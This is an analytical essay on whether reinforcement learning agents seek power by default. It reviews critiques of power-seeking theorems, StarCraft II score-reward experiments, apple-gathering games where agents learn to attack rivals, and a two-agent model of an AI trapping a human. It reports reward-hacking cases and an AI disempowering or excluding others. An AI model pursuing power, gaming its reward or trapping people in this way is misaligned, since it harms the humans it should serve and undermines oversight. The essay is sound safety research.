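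Thorstad examines an informal defence of the strong version. Its premises are that humanity will soon deploy many misaligned agents, and that misaligned agents would probably pursue some things to the point of disempowering humanity. He thinks the meaning of "misaligned" shifts between the two. The first premise is easy to accept because even a system that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned, but such a system would be very unlikely to disempower humanity for tea. The second premise holds only if the agents care far too little about human disempowerment, or value something else so much that it outweighs any harm to people.

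Thorstad doubts that faults in training could produce misalignment on that scale. He accepts that smaller faults occur. One agent, rewarded for leaving few tomatoes visibly unwatered, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, and where keys were plentiful it collected keys and ignored the chests. But he argues that no known case is nearly severe enough, and that many involve very simple systems. Language models understand instructions far better. He told GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

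A StarCraft II agent is a simple system of this type, so Thorstad could discount even a flawless demonstration of resource seeking in the game. But his own evidence is weak. GPT-4o's answer shows that a language model can explain what is wrong with a monstrous plan, but not what the model would do after long training that rewarded part of the plan, which nobody can find out by asking it.

He has three further objections to the power-seeking theorems, which he tests in their original 2021 form. The first is that they suggest an agent already determined to disempower humanity would resist being switched off, when the argument first needs a reason to expect such an agent.

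His second objection is a thought experiment that replaces the single "shut down" state with Dreamland, a vast network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things, like counting sheep. Since Dreamland contains more options than the rest of the world, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. If a defender accepts this, then adding a Dreamland is an easy remedy for the danger. If the defender replies that a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike, then counting states was already a poor guide to what such an agent would do.

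The third objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the numbers were swapped, he would rob her. If blackmail and murder were added to the list, most rearrangements would favour some crime, but that doesn't make him more likely to commit one. We can predict behaviour from a count of possible rewards only if we know how the agent got its values. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the StarCraft II prediction, because the designer picks the weights and normally rewards at least one resource. But a result that depends on the designer's choice to reward minerals is weak evidence about agents with other goals.

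### When power is worth predicting

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, partly answers criticism of this sort. Thorstad had already questioned how relevant the theorems are to existential risk in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney thinks such criticism shows that the thesis lacks support, not that it is false, and tries to give a more general argument for it.

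He starts with an agent that faces a tree of choices and chance events, ending in one of at least three possible outcomes. The agent maximises expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. From each position in the tree, it can bring about a set of lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. To represent ignorance of the agent's goals, he draws its utilities at random under three conditions: no outcome gets special treatment, no assignment of utilities is ruled out, and the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, which he makes precise in four ways.

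| Notion of power | Position A gives more power than B if | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and others | is more likely to choose A than B |
| Interiority | A extends B's range of lotteries in every direction | almost certainly chooses A |
| Permuted inclusion | A would include B's range, and more, after a relabelling of outcomes | is at least as likely to choose A as B |
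| Permuted interiority | A would extend B's relabelled range in every direction | is more likely to choose A than B |

Survival fits the first notion well. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, which is whatever happens in the world without it, and a surviving agent could roughly reproduce that lottery by doing nothing. Resources fit less well. Tarsney suggests that money or energy might extend an agent's range of options in every direction, but admits that this takes quite a bit of idealisation. In StarCraft II, minerals spent on a barracks can't also be spent on a second base, so most real choices open some possibilities and close others.

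For such choices, he proves that no ranking can cover every pair of positions and still predict, for all random agents, which position they are more likely to choose. A version of his example with four outcomes shows why. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving a one-in-three chance of each of the others. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to a half, leaving a one-in-six chance of each of the others. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 gets 1 from the first position and 5/6 from the second. An agent that values only one outcome gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second, so neither position simply has more power. Similarly, a player content with any ending except elimination would prefer walls, while one who cares only about holding the whole map would prefer the army.

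The exception is an agent with a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser could do better than that, whatever it values, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Most such agents would therefore have reason to seek it, unless their prospects were already very good or trying would greatly set back their goals. Tarsney thinks the thesis may predict rather little where many parties hold power and none can hope to dominate.

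A two-player war game is therefore an unusually favourable place to look for power seeking, because one side can hope to dominate and its control comes at the other's expense. Tarsney notes that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If a group of friends are so meek that they would all accept anyone's choice of pizza toppings, each has absolute power over the pizza. A result from StarCraft II would thus carry over most easily to situations with a single prize and few rivals. Even so, Tarsney is less dismissive than Thorstad, and remarks that a 50 per cent chance of power seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. But he assumes that his agents maximise expected utility. He mentions an argument that optimisation would eliminate any other kind of agent, because such agents are open to sure losses, but he is sceptical of it. The doubt about exploration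 therefore applies to his agents too.

### A bounty for an example

The question of what a game could show also came up on a forum where one user offered 100 dollars for an example of instrumental convergence. The user wanted a real case for testing a mathematical definition of corrigibility, roughly an AI's willingness to accept correction. The example had to be surprising, reproducible and natural, in the sense that nobody had built it to demonstrate instrumental convergence.

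One commenter found the requirement of surprise perverse, arguing that instrumental convergence is commonplace and that a theory should pass ordinary tests first. The commenter suggested taking any game with resources or a currency and checking whether an agent trained to play it acquires them. AlphaStar should count as an example, the commenter said, and so should an agent that gathers gold, science and food in the empire-building game Civilization IV. The commenter thought there must be dozens of examples already.

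The bounty's author replied that taking over the world is the intended way to win Civilization, and that the interesting cases are those with a correct solution that doesn't involve it. For example, an AI asked to duplicate a strawberry could just do so, or it could first take over the world to research strawberries. The commenter objected that even just duplicating the strawberry would take resources, equipment and a lot of biotechnology. The author agreed, but wanted the AI to stay within a budget or decline the task.

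Another participant thought the author was looking for an agent rewarded for something simple, such as collecting resources, that went on to take over its game. The participant searched for an hour and found none, but guessed that two StarCraft agents rewarded for gathering would start fighting for control of the map if trained long enough. The first commenter objected that this was much narrower than "instrumental convergence", like asking for a car and meaning a red 2005 Toyota Camry. The eventual winner was a modified chess engine.

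The first commenter has the stronger argument about terminology, since acquiring resources is a standard example of instrumental convergence, but the bounty's author has the better test. If a game can't be won without an army, an agent that builds one has shown only that it learned the game. Rewarding the agent for minerals allows a more informative test. Researchers could place it on a map with more minerals than both players could mine before time runs out, against a rival that never attacks. The agent could then complete the task by mining peacefully, so destroying the rival would go beyond what the task required. If the agent attacks only when minerals run short or the rival is dangerous, it is doing what increases its reward, as the first commenter expected.

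### What the evidence has to settle

1. Do gathering and survival both appear under a resource reward? An agent that mines well and then dies may simply never have discovered defence. One can check by starting some training matches with an army already in place. If the agent then learns to defend, exploration was the obstacle.
2. Does attack follow? It matters whether the rival threatened the agent or competed for scarce minerals, since an attack in either case may be no more than sound economics.
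3. How much do opponents and training settings change? If the weights stay the same and a different opponent or discount factor turns a survivor into a casualty, the reward alone doesn't decide.
4. Is gathering a means? Since a mineral reward pays for mining directly, the evidence has to come from agents that gather resources their reward leaves out.
5. Does the behaviour carry over to new maps, new rivals and tasks outside the game? Thorstad's and Tarsney's doubts bear mainly on this question, and an agent could satisfy Turner's prediction in every match it plays without answering it.

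## What StarCraft II agents did when rewarded for score

The closest thing to a test of Turner's prediction predates it. When Vinyals and colleagues opened StarCraft II to researchers in 2017, they trained some agents on the win/loss reward and others on the Blizzard score, against the same opponent. No agent won a match, but the two groups failed in different ways, and the difference helps show whether agents rewarded for resources gather them and stay in the game.

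### The 2017 experiment

The matches took place on Abyssal Reef LE, a map used in ranked online play and professional competition. Both sides played Terran, the faction whose buildings can fly. The agents faced the easiest of the game's ten scripted opponents. A match still undecided after 30 minutes counted as a tie.

Vinyals and colleagues compared three neural networks. Atari-net, which they adapted from earlier work on Atari games, shrinks the picture of the game during processing. FullyConv keeps the picture at full resolution, which should make it easier to choose where on the screen to click. FullyConv LSTM adds a memory, while the other two use only the current observation.

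The researchers trained each method 100 times with randomly drawn settings, such as the learning rate, and reported the full-game results of the best settings. Each run lasted 600 million actions. At 180 actions a minute, that is more than six years of continuous play, or at least 110,000 matches.

The runs were long, but each update used the rewards from at most 40 actions, about 13 seconds of play, and relied on the network's own prediction for all later rewards. If a soldier trained now saves the base five minutes later, the decision to train it gets credit only once the network has learned to predict the benefit that far in advance.

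### What the full-game agents learned

None of the agents trained on the win/loss reward developed a workable strategy. The most successful, a FullyConv network without memory, avoided what Vinyals and colleagues call "constant losses" by lifting its buildings off the ground and moving them out of range. The easiest opponent then had trouble finishing the match within 30 minutes. Each escape gave the agent a reward of 0 instead of −1, but brought it no closer to winning. This purely passive play helped the agent survive but not gather, because a Terran headquarters can't take in minerals while it is in the air.

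Most of the agents trained on the Blizzard score learned to let their workers keep mining, and built no more units or buildings. Workers are already mining early in the match, and an untrained agent's random commands pull them away. A video DeepMind (2017) released with its announcement of the research shows an agent early in training failing to keep its workers mining.

This was poor play even by the standard of the agents' own reward. Producing a new worker does not lower the Blizzard score, and everything the worker mines raises it. An agent that never produces another worker misses that income for the whole match. Since the reward favored expanding, the fault must lie in how the agents were trained, much as critics of Turner's reasoning would expect.

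It is less clear whether these agents survived. Vinyals and colleagues plotted the full-game results as curves, without stating final scores or the number of ties and defeats. The only win rate they gave is zero. An agent rewarded for winning or losing had to fly its buildings away to avoid constant defeat, so even the easiest opponent could evidently destroy a weak base. An agent that only mined and had no soldiers probably lost many matches too, but this is an inference.

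The flying buildings show that the training method could find a way to survive, at least with one network and one group of settings. They don't establish that the score reward kept the other agents from finding it. A win/loss agent gives up no reward by flying away, whereas a score-trained agent would lose its income for as long as its headquarters stayed in the air. It might have had good reason to stay on the ground until an attack was close, and would then have needed to learn exactly when to leave.

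### Gathering and soldiers in the mini-games

The same researchers built seven mini-games, short tasks on small maps with their own rewards, which show more clearly what the agents could and couldn't learn. Two of the four in the table reward gathering. In CollectMineralShards, the agent uses two soldiers to pick up minerals scattered around a map. In CollectMineralsAndGas, it starts with a small base and gets points for the resources it collects before time runs out. Of the other two, BuildMarines rewards the agent for training marines, the basic Terran soldier, and DefeatRoaches gives it nine marines and rewards it for killing enemy creatures and keeping its own soldiers alive.

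Each entry is an average score. For the three trained networks, it comes from the best of the 100 runs.

| Player | Mineral shards | Minerals and gas | Build marines | Defeat roaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 17 | 12 | below 1 | 1 |
| Best untrained network | 32 | 2,318 | 8 | 51 |
| Atari-net | 96 | 3,356 | below 1 | 101 |
| FullyConv | 103 | 3,978 | 3 | 100 |
| FullyConv LSTM | 104 | 3,351 | 6 | 98 |
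| DeepMind game tester (novice) | 133 | 6,880 | 138 | 41 |
| Grandmaster (professional level) | 177 | 7,566 | 133 | 215 |

In the minerals and gas game, an agent that acted at random collected almost nothing. The best untrained network, which Vinyals and colleagues picked from many random ones after 20 matches each, collected 2,318. Much of the score seems to come from not disturbing the workers. Atari-net and FullyConv LSTM finished within five points of each other, as one would expect if both had learned little more than to leave the workers alone. Only the best FullyConv agent learned to train more workers and send them to mine, and it collected 53 per cent of the grandmaster's total. These agents gathered resources but fell far short of the maximum, even in a task that rewards nothing else, whereas Turner expected an agent with a positive weight to gather as much as possible.

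BuildMarines helps explain why the full-game agents had no army. To score, an agent must train workers, mine, and build supply depots and a barracks before it can train marines. The designers had removed every unnecessary action, yet the best trained network averaged 6 marines, while both humans averaged more than 130. In DefeatRoaches, which provides the soldiers, all three networks scored more than twice as much as the novice. The networks could therefore learn to use an army they were given, but they hardly learned to build one even when rewarded for it. In the full game, an army helps the Blizzard score only by preventing later losses, so the agents' lack of one shows very little about what the reward encouraged.

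Vinyals and colleagues also trained similar networks to copy human players, using 800,000 recorded games. One of these networks, playing the full game with all its actions available, produced more soldiers than any of the reinforcement learning agents did in the simplified BuildMarines task. The networks could therefore represent the necessary behaviour, but the reinforcement learning agents had rarely come across it by trial and error.

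### Turner's three cases

The 2017 results don't cover Turner's case of negative weights, because nobody trained an agent to get rid of its resources. For weights of zero, the best available comparison is the agent that acts at random, since A3C's exploration term would then be the main influence left on the policy. The random agent scored 12 points, which suggests that an agent with zero weights would wreck its own economy. This fits Turner's expectation that it would soon lose, but the score comes from a mini-game, not a match against an opponent.

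The results partly support the case of positive weights. The agents kept earning income but mostly failed to increase it, and whether they survived is unknown. Even if they did, the experiment would still differ from Turner's in several ways.

The Blizzard score counts units and buildings as well as unspent resources, so buying a soldier doesn't lower a score-trained agent's reward, while Turner's agent would lose reward equal to the soldier's full price. If score-trained agents built no soldiers, the same training method would be unlikely to produce an army under Turner's reward, which gives less incentive to build one. Defence would be harder to interpret, because the Blizzard score directly penalises losing buildings.

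The timing differs too. Turner's agent receives its reward at the end, while the 2017 agents received the change in score at every step. Without discounting, this makes no difference, because the changes add up to the final score *S<sub>T</sub>* minus the starting score *S*<sub>0</sub>:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(S_{t+1}-S_t)=S_T-S_0$$

Discounting greatly reduces the effect of a late loss on an agent's return. Suppose an agent gains one point per step from mining for 500 steps and then loses a base worth 400 points. Without discounting, the loss cancels 80 per cent of what the agent earned. With a discount factor of 0.99, the mining is worth about 99 points at the start of the match, and the loss subtracts fewer than 3.

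Vinyals and colleagues also tried only one set of weights, all of them positive, so they couldn't observe how behaviour changes with α. They selected the best of many randomly drawn settings, whereas Turner's *f*(*T* | α) is the probability of an outcome when the settings are fixed. One good run in 100 would show that an outcome was possible, but not that it was likely.

### Agents that could build an army

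The 2017 agents are now a historical baseline. The following year, Pang, Liu and colleagues made the exploration problem much easier in *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018). They searched expert replays for common sequences of commands, such as selecting a worker and having it construct a building, and let the agent use each sequence as a single action. They also used a controller that chose every eight seconds between a policy that ran the base and another that ran the battle.

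Their agent played a simplified game on a small map, with two types of soldier, no second mining base and a 15-minute limit. It won more than 99 per cent of its matches against the easiest scripted opponent and 93 per cent against the seventh level, the hardest that doesn't cheat. With a battle policy that attacked fixed positions, it learned to train workers first, then soldiers, and to attack once it had enough soldiers. In this setup, the reward combined the match result with counts of workers, buildings and soldiers.

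Pang and colleagues also tried the Blizzard score as the reward, against the second level. They found that a higher score did not always bring more wins, and that an agent busy improving its score may ignore a chance to attack the enemy base and miss its best opportunity to win. Lack of skill explains this passivity less convincingly than it did in 2017, because the same type of agent could learn to win under other rewards. The passivity looks more like a consequence of the reward. But the comparison covers only wins, and Turner's prediction is about how often the score-trained agent was destroyed and how often it ran out of time.

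In another version, they kept a reward for the result and a time penalty, and took the intermediate rewards from separate parts of the Blizzard score. The base policy's reward depended on the value of its units and buildings and on how long its workers and production buildings stood idle. The battle policy's reward depended on the value of what it destroyed. This version did only slightly worse than their best one. The score can evidently help an agent learn to win, as long as another part of the reward favours winning.

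### A single-player comparison in Minecraft

A small research project tested survival more directly in Minecraft, where the threats are hunger and the monsters that appear at night. The researchers started with a large network that had learned from videos of human play and then from rewards for obtaining a diamond pickaxe. They rewarded it for collecting items, with 1 point for common ones such as wood, 5 for coal and similar resources, and 25 for rare materials. It got no reward for eating, sheltering or staying alive. The agent gathered both common and rare items effectively, but it consistently died of hunger or in night attacks and developed no protective behaviour. Another agent, trained from the same starting network, was rewarded for exploring and staying alive and heavily penalised for damage and death. It learned to avoid monsters, drowning and falls. The researchers concluded that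 the connection between collecting items and surviving was too indirect for the agent to learn through their training. This is modest evidence against the unconditional form of the prediction. The starting network had no strategies for finding food or building shelter, so the first agent's failure could also be expected if the learning process wasn't good enough, and Turner's Minecraft prediction allowed for that.

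### The experiment that is still missing

Nobody appears to have published the experiment Turner described, which varies the weights but keeps the opponent and learning regime the same. An unpublished run may well exist, since a hobbyist could attempt a simplified version. *MiniHedgemony Asymmetric Reward Structures in Self Play Wargames*, a student project, is similar in that it varies the reward and keeps the available actions and starting conditions fixed, but it uses a different game and its agents learn by self-play.

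StarCraft II agents are now strong enough for the test. *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that DeepMind's agent of the same name reached the game's top league that year. *SCC* (2020) describes an agent called StarCraft Commander that beat grandmasters in test matches and top professionals at a live event, using about a tenth of the computation of earlier work. Both projects set out to beat strong players, so their success shows what training can achieve, but not what a resource reward would produce.

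Both also drew on human games, which suggests a way around the exploration problem. Researchers could train identical copies of a network that already plays competently, each with a different α. An agent rewarded for minerals would then start out knowing how to build an army, and training would show whether it kept building one. A copy trained with every weight in α set to zero would be an essential control. If it kept defending its base just as well, the defence would have come from the human players the network had imitated rather than from the reward for minerals.

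## When resource gatherers attack their rivals

The StarCraft II agents of 2017 hardly ever built an army, so we can't tell from their matches whether an agent rewarded only for resources would use one against a competitor. In another DeepMind experiment, described in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents to collect apples and gave every agent a weapon from its first move. The agents earned one point per apple and nothing for attacking, yet in some pairs they learned to attack each other.

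### Apples and a beam

In the game Gathering, two agents move around a small grid collecting apples. A collected apple grows back after a fixed number of steps, *N*<sub>apple</sub>. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead. Two hits remove the other agent from the game for *N*<sub>tagged</sub> steps. Leibo and colleagues call this tagging. Neither agent gains or loses points for a tag, so an agent's only reason to fire is to have the apples to itself for a while.

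An agent has eight possible actions: stepping in any of four directions, turning left or right, firing, and standing still. At the start of training it picks among them at random, so it fires about once every eight actions. It could easily land its first tag by accident, whereas a StarCraft II agent first has to build an army.

The agents learned by Q-learning, which differs from the policy gradient methods behind the StarCraft II results. Each agent had its own network, which estimated the return *Q*(*o*, *a*) that would follow each action *a* after observation *o*. The agent usually chose the action with the highest estimate, but still acted at random a tenth of the time at the end of training. After every step, the algorithm moved the estimate for the chosen action towards

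$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(o',a')$$

where *r* is the reward just received and *o*′ is the next observation. A shot earns no reward, so its estimate can rise only if the network has learned that an empty field leads to more apples.

The two agents learned independently. Each treated the other as part of the environment and did not reason about what the other was learning. An agent could therefore learn to attack without any concept of a competitor, as long as firing at the moving red square led to more apples.

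Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to grow back and how long a tag lasted. They trained the agents for 40 million steps in each setting, or 40,000 matches of 1,000 steps. They measured aggression as the number of shots divided by the time both agents were in play. Missed shots count, so an agent that fires constantly and always misses still scores as aggressive.

Agents became highly aggressive when apples were scarce or a tag removed the rival for a long time. They fired less when the removal was short, and were fairly peaceful when apples were plentiful. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted, and when the rate of fire changed later, it nearly always rose. Rewarding agents only for gathering can therefore lead them to attack, as a participant in the bounty discussion had guessed would happen between StarCraft agents.

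### When an attack pays

A simple calculation shows why scarcity matters so much. Suppose that two agents share the apples and each collects 0.5 per step. An attack costs one of them three steps without apples, after which it has ten steps alone at 1 apple per step. Over these 13 steps, the discounted returns are

$$\text{share}=\frac{0.5\,(1-\gamma^{13})}{1-\gamma},\qquad \text{attack}=\frac{\gamma^{3}-\gamma^{13}}{1-\gamma}$$

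so attacking pays when γ<sup>3</sup> − 0.5γ<sup>13</sup> is greater than 0.5. At γ = 0.9 the left side is 0.60, and at γ = 0.8 it is 0.48. The change comes at about 0.81.

| Discount factor | Return from sharing | Return from attacking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.36 | 2.29 |
| 0.9 | 3.73 | 4.75 |
| 0.99 | 6.12 | 9.28 |

If apples are so abundant that both agents collect 1 per step, the attacker gives up three steps of collecting apples and gains nothing, so attacking is not worthwhile at any discount factor. Between these extremes, at γ = 0.99, attacking is worthwhile as long as sharing yields less than about 0.76 apples per step. The length of the removal also matters. At γ = 0.9, if sharing again yields 0.5 apples per step, a tag has to remove the rival for at least five steps to make up for the three steps the attacker loses.

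An attack in StarCraft II takes much longer to produce a benefit. Suppose an agent must halve its income for five minutes, or 900 steps, to raise an army. It can then destroy the rival's economy and permanently double its own original income. Attacking increases the agent's total discounted reward if γ<sup>900</sup> is greater than a third. This value is 0.41 at γ = 0.999, but about 0.0001 at γ = 0.99. An agent trained with γ = 0.99 that never attacks may therefore have learned to maximise its discounted reward.

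The calculation ignores the rival's ability to tag back. Leibo and colleagues took peaceful policies from settings where apples were plentiful and tagged agents were removed only briefly, took aggressive policies from the opposite settings, and made them play each other. Most of the resulting conflicts were prisoner's dilemmas, in which each agent did better by being aggressive whatever the other did, yet two aggressive agents collected less than two peaceful ones. The motives for aggression are greed, since a tag leaves all the apples to the attacker, and fear of being tagged. Two aggressive agents typically take turns tagging each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one gets none.

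Turner expected an agent rewarded for a resource to gather as much of it as possible. In a prisoner's dilemma, two agents that each pursue this aim end up with fewer apples than they could have had. This can happen even when training works properly.

Researchers still use Gathering, but not every version makes apples scarce. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), which tests policies written by language models, describes a version with about 120 apples that each grow back after 25 steps. The field could supply nearly five apples per step, more than four agents could pick at one per step each. Agents also spend steps walking between apples, which slows their picking, so a few agents would have little reason to fight.

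### What a successful attack is worth

*Signal Use and Emergent Cooperation* (2025) describes simulated creatures that earn rewards by fetching bricks. In early trials, the winner of a fight received no reward, but the loser dropped its brick and could not act for 5, 20 or 50 seconds. Fights were comparatively rare, because most creatures did better by fetching bricks than by risking a defeat. The researcher wanted some creatures to specialise in attack and defence, so added a direct reward for winning, which produced the desired amount of combat. The early trials show that rewarding agents for gathering does not always lead to frequent fighting. The later change suggests caution about demonstrations of "emergent" fighting in which the designer rewarded agents for combat.

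*α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) uses versions of two apple games in which a hit moves the other agent to a random starting place instead of removing it. In one of them, CleanUp, apples grow only if the agents keep a river clean. Firing tended to decrease during training under every algorithm tested, settling at 50 to 100 shots per match. The weaker weapon may be one reason. Another may be that an agent in CleanUp benefits when its rivals clean the river. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

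In a much larger foraging study, *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) simulated populations of more than 60,000 agents that need water, energy and biomass to survive and reproduce. Agents can get food by killing, because a dead agent drops whatever it was carrying and its killer can eat what it drops. Agents that could see attacked less often than blind agents, but about 75 per cent of their attacks killed. The researchers interpret this as specialised predation. Blind agents sometimes had high kill rates too, apparently because they had crowded together, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The agents received no reward, and their networks changed only through mutation and inheritance. The study therefore shows that competition for resources can produce attackers without reinforcement learning, but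 it doesn't test what a resource reward does.

### Foresight, experience and network size

Leibo and colleagues also asked how the learner affects aggression, and compared Gathering with a second game in which cooperation is the harder skill. In Wolfpack, two agents play wolves chasing prey. When one touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, which is higher if both are there. In the game's story, two wolves can protect a carcass from scavengers better than one. The uncooperative strategy is to hunt alone.

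The wolves captured the prey together more often when the bonus for doing so was larger or the allowed distance was greater. Sometimes they met first and hunted as a pair, and sometimes one wolf found the prey and waited for the other.

In both games, the researchers varied the discount factor, the size of the network's hidden layers, and the number of recent experiences the network learned from, comparing the default of 100,000 with a million.

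| Change to the learner | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor | more firing | more lone hunting |
| More stored experience | less firing | less lone hunting |
| Larger network | more firing | less lone hunting |

The effect of the discount factor in Gathering matches the break-even calculation, because tagging brings apples only later. When apples were very abundant, even agents with high discount factors did not learn to attack. Leibo and colleagues suggest that more stored experience helps agents in Gathering learn to dodge the beam more than it helps them learn to aim, and that it gives the wolves in Wolfpack more opportunity to learn to hunt together.

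Larger networks led agents to tag their rivals more in Gathering but to cooperate more in Wolfpack. A larger network seems to help with the harder strategy in each game. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples while almost ignoring its rival, but has to track a moving target to tag it. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is simple and hunting together requires coordination. This explanation fits both games, but Leibo and colleagues inferred it from the results and did not measure the difficulty of each strategy separately.

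The press gave more attention to the finding about aggression than to the one about cooperation. SiliconANGLE (2017) wrote that "a smarter AI was more likely to be aggressive rather than cooperative". Quartz's *Google’s AI got “highly aggressive” when competition got stressful* stated near the top that more intelligent networks become aggressive sooner where aggression pays, and only later reported that the larger networks cooperated more in Wolfpack. It also mistook the 40 million training steps for 40 million rounds, overstating the number of matches a thousandfold. Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Understanding Agent Cooperation* that a greater capacity for complex strategies may produce either more or less cooperation, depending on the situation. "Smarter" is also a poor description of the larger network, because the experiment compared two sizes of small network and did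 not measure intelligence.

More recent work on a different type of agent also links scarcity to harm from more capable agents, although the harm was an overloaded resource rather than an attack. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) studied groups of AI agents that repeatedly choose whether to try to use a shared resource of limited capacity. When the resource was scarce, reinforcement learning and a greater variety of AI models made dangerous overload more likely. Johnson concludes that whether sophistication helps or harms depends on the ratio of capacity to population.

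### Attacks that preserve the resource

In Gathering, apples always grow back. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) instead uses a game where a group can permanently destroy its food supply. The chance that an empty square produces a new apple depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it. The chance per step is 10 per cent with more than four apples nearby, 5 per cent with three or four, and 1 per cent with one or two. With none nearby, no apple grows there for the rest of the match.

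A single hit from the beam removes an agent for 25 steps, again with no reward or penalty. The agents were independent Q-learners with a discount factor of 0.99, like the default agents in Gathering, but up to twelve of them shared a map. It is hard to judge such a group from one agent's return, so Perolat and colleagues used four measures.

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | apples collected by the whole group, per step |
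| Equality | 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the agents' totals |
| Sustainability | average step at which agents collect their apples |
| Peace | average number of agents in play |

The Gini coefficient is a standard measure of inequality. If *R<sup>i</sup>* is the total for agent *i* and there are *N* agents, equality is

$$E=1-\frac{\sum_i\sum_j|R^i-R^j|}{2N\sum_i R^i}$$

Equality is 1 when all agents have equal totals, and 1/12 when one of twelve agents takes every apple. Sustainability is about 500 when agents collect apples at a steady rate throughout a 1,000-step match, and about 250 when they collect steadily but the apples run out halfway through.

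An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably. With several agents, training went through three phases. In the first, which lasted roughly 900 matches, the agents became better at finding apples and soon stopped using the beam, which brought them no benefit. Apples remained plentiful. In the second, the agents harvested so well that they stripped the map by about the middle of each match. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting at random.

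After about 1,500 matches, the agents began to tag each other, first where apples were very scarce and later where they were more plentiful. Peace declined, but efficiency and sustainability recovered and eventually slightly exceeded their original levels. With some agents always out of the game, the rest could harvest without exhausting the apples. If the group lands one hit every five steps, for example, about five agents are out at any time. When the researchers disabled the tagging beam, the group harvested much less sustainably.

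None of the agents in the group had learned restraint. *Gossip Agents* (2026), a study of reputation among learning agents, likewise attributes the recovery in this game, now usually called Harvest, to the exclusion of competitors. Conflict raised the group's total in Harvest because overharvesting was an even greater threat. In Gathering, where apples always return, mutual aggression only reduced what the two agents collected.

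Exclusion became clearer when Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of twelve agents. Although it was rewarded only for apples, that agent learned to hold a small territory, drive the others away and harvest sustainably inside it. It collected more apples than the others, which used up the apples on the rest of the map. This is the closest these foraging experiments come to an agent defending a mineral field.

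The researchers then armed every agent and added walls. Inequality rose on maps where each region had a single entrance, because the first agent to learn to guard an entrance could take most of the rewards. Its advantage eventually disappeared on a map with four similar regions. On another map, where one region grew apples faster, the other agents never caught up. Learning first gave no such advantage when regions had more entrances or there were no walls.

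Late in training, agents that tagged others with the beam did better than those that didn't, regardless of how many agents tagged. An agent maximizing only its own apples would therefore always choose to tag, although the average return was highest when seven agents did not. Early in training, however, an additional agent that didn't tag reduced everyone's returns.

Later experiments show that a group may never recover from the collapse. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), the total reward of two types of baseline agent playing Harvest peaked, then fell and settled well below the peak, with hardly any apples left at the end of a match. Agents with built-in preferences for altruism and fairness kept improving and did not exhaust the apples. In the open version of Harvest in *SocialJax* (2025), a newer set of these games, a single selfish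 agent severely reduces the others' returns by taking the last apple in a patch. Agents that learn to gather well can therefore end up with less, and they do not necessarily go on to learn to attack.

### Conflict between agents with unrelated goals

In both apple games the agents want the same thing, so it isn't very surprising that they compete. Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, examined agents with unrelated goals. They extended Turner's measure of power, the average return that an agent could obtain over many random reward functions, to a world with two agents. Agent H represents a human and agent A a powerful AI that learns much faster. The calculation has four steps:

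1. Draw a random reward function for each agent, with no connection between the two.
2. Find the best policy for H while A moves at random.
3. Freeze that policy, and find the best policy for A against it.
4. Calculate each agent's return from every starting position when these two policies meet, and average over many draws.

For H, this gives

$$\text{POWER}_H(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb E\big[V_H^{\pi_H}(s\mid\gamma,\pi_A)-R_H(s)\big]$$

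where *V* is the discounted return of H when it follows its frozen policy π<sub>H</sub> and A follows π<sub>A</sub>. The formula for A swaps the roles. H cannot adapt once A has learned to exploit it, so the definition measures what each agent can expect in a world where A has the advantage.

Harris and Suo calculated both values for every pair of positions in a 31-square maze, then correlated them. A negative correlation means positions good for one agent tend to be bad for the other. They repeated the calculation with a rule that the agents can't occupy the same square, which allows one to block the other.

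| Discount factor | Agents can share a square | Agents block each other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, although the agents' goals are unrelated. Blocking reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents because both have fewer immediate options when they stand next to each other, so both benefit from keeping apart. Blocking increased the conflict between far-sighted agents because A had the most power when H was in a dead-end corridor and A was two steps from being able to trap it there. The value of this position appeared fairly abruptly as the discount factor rose above about 0.9.

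Longer planning does not always increase conflict. Without blocking, the far-sighted agents' interests were less opposed than the short-sighted agents', and with blocking the correlation was the same for both. Foresight made A value a trap only when blocking allowed it to set one. Similarly, the beam in Gathering lets an agent with a high discount factor exclude its rival now to benefit later.

The negative correlations without blocking also depend on how Harris and Suo assign rewards. Each agent's reward is a random number for every pair of positions, so the rewards available to H change completely whenever A moves. The agents can interfere with each other this way even though they never compete for an apple or block each other. An agent rewarded for minerals has a more stable goal, and a rival rewarded only for gas might hardly affect it.

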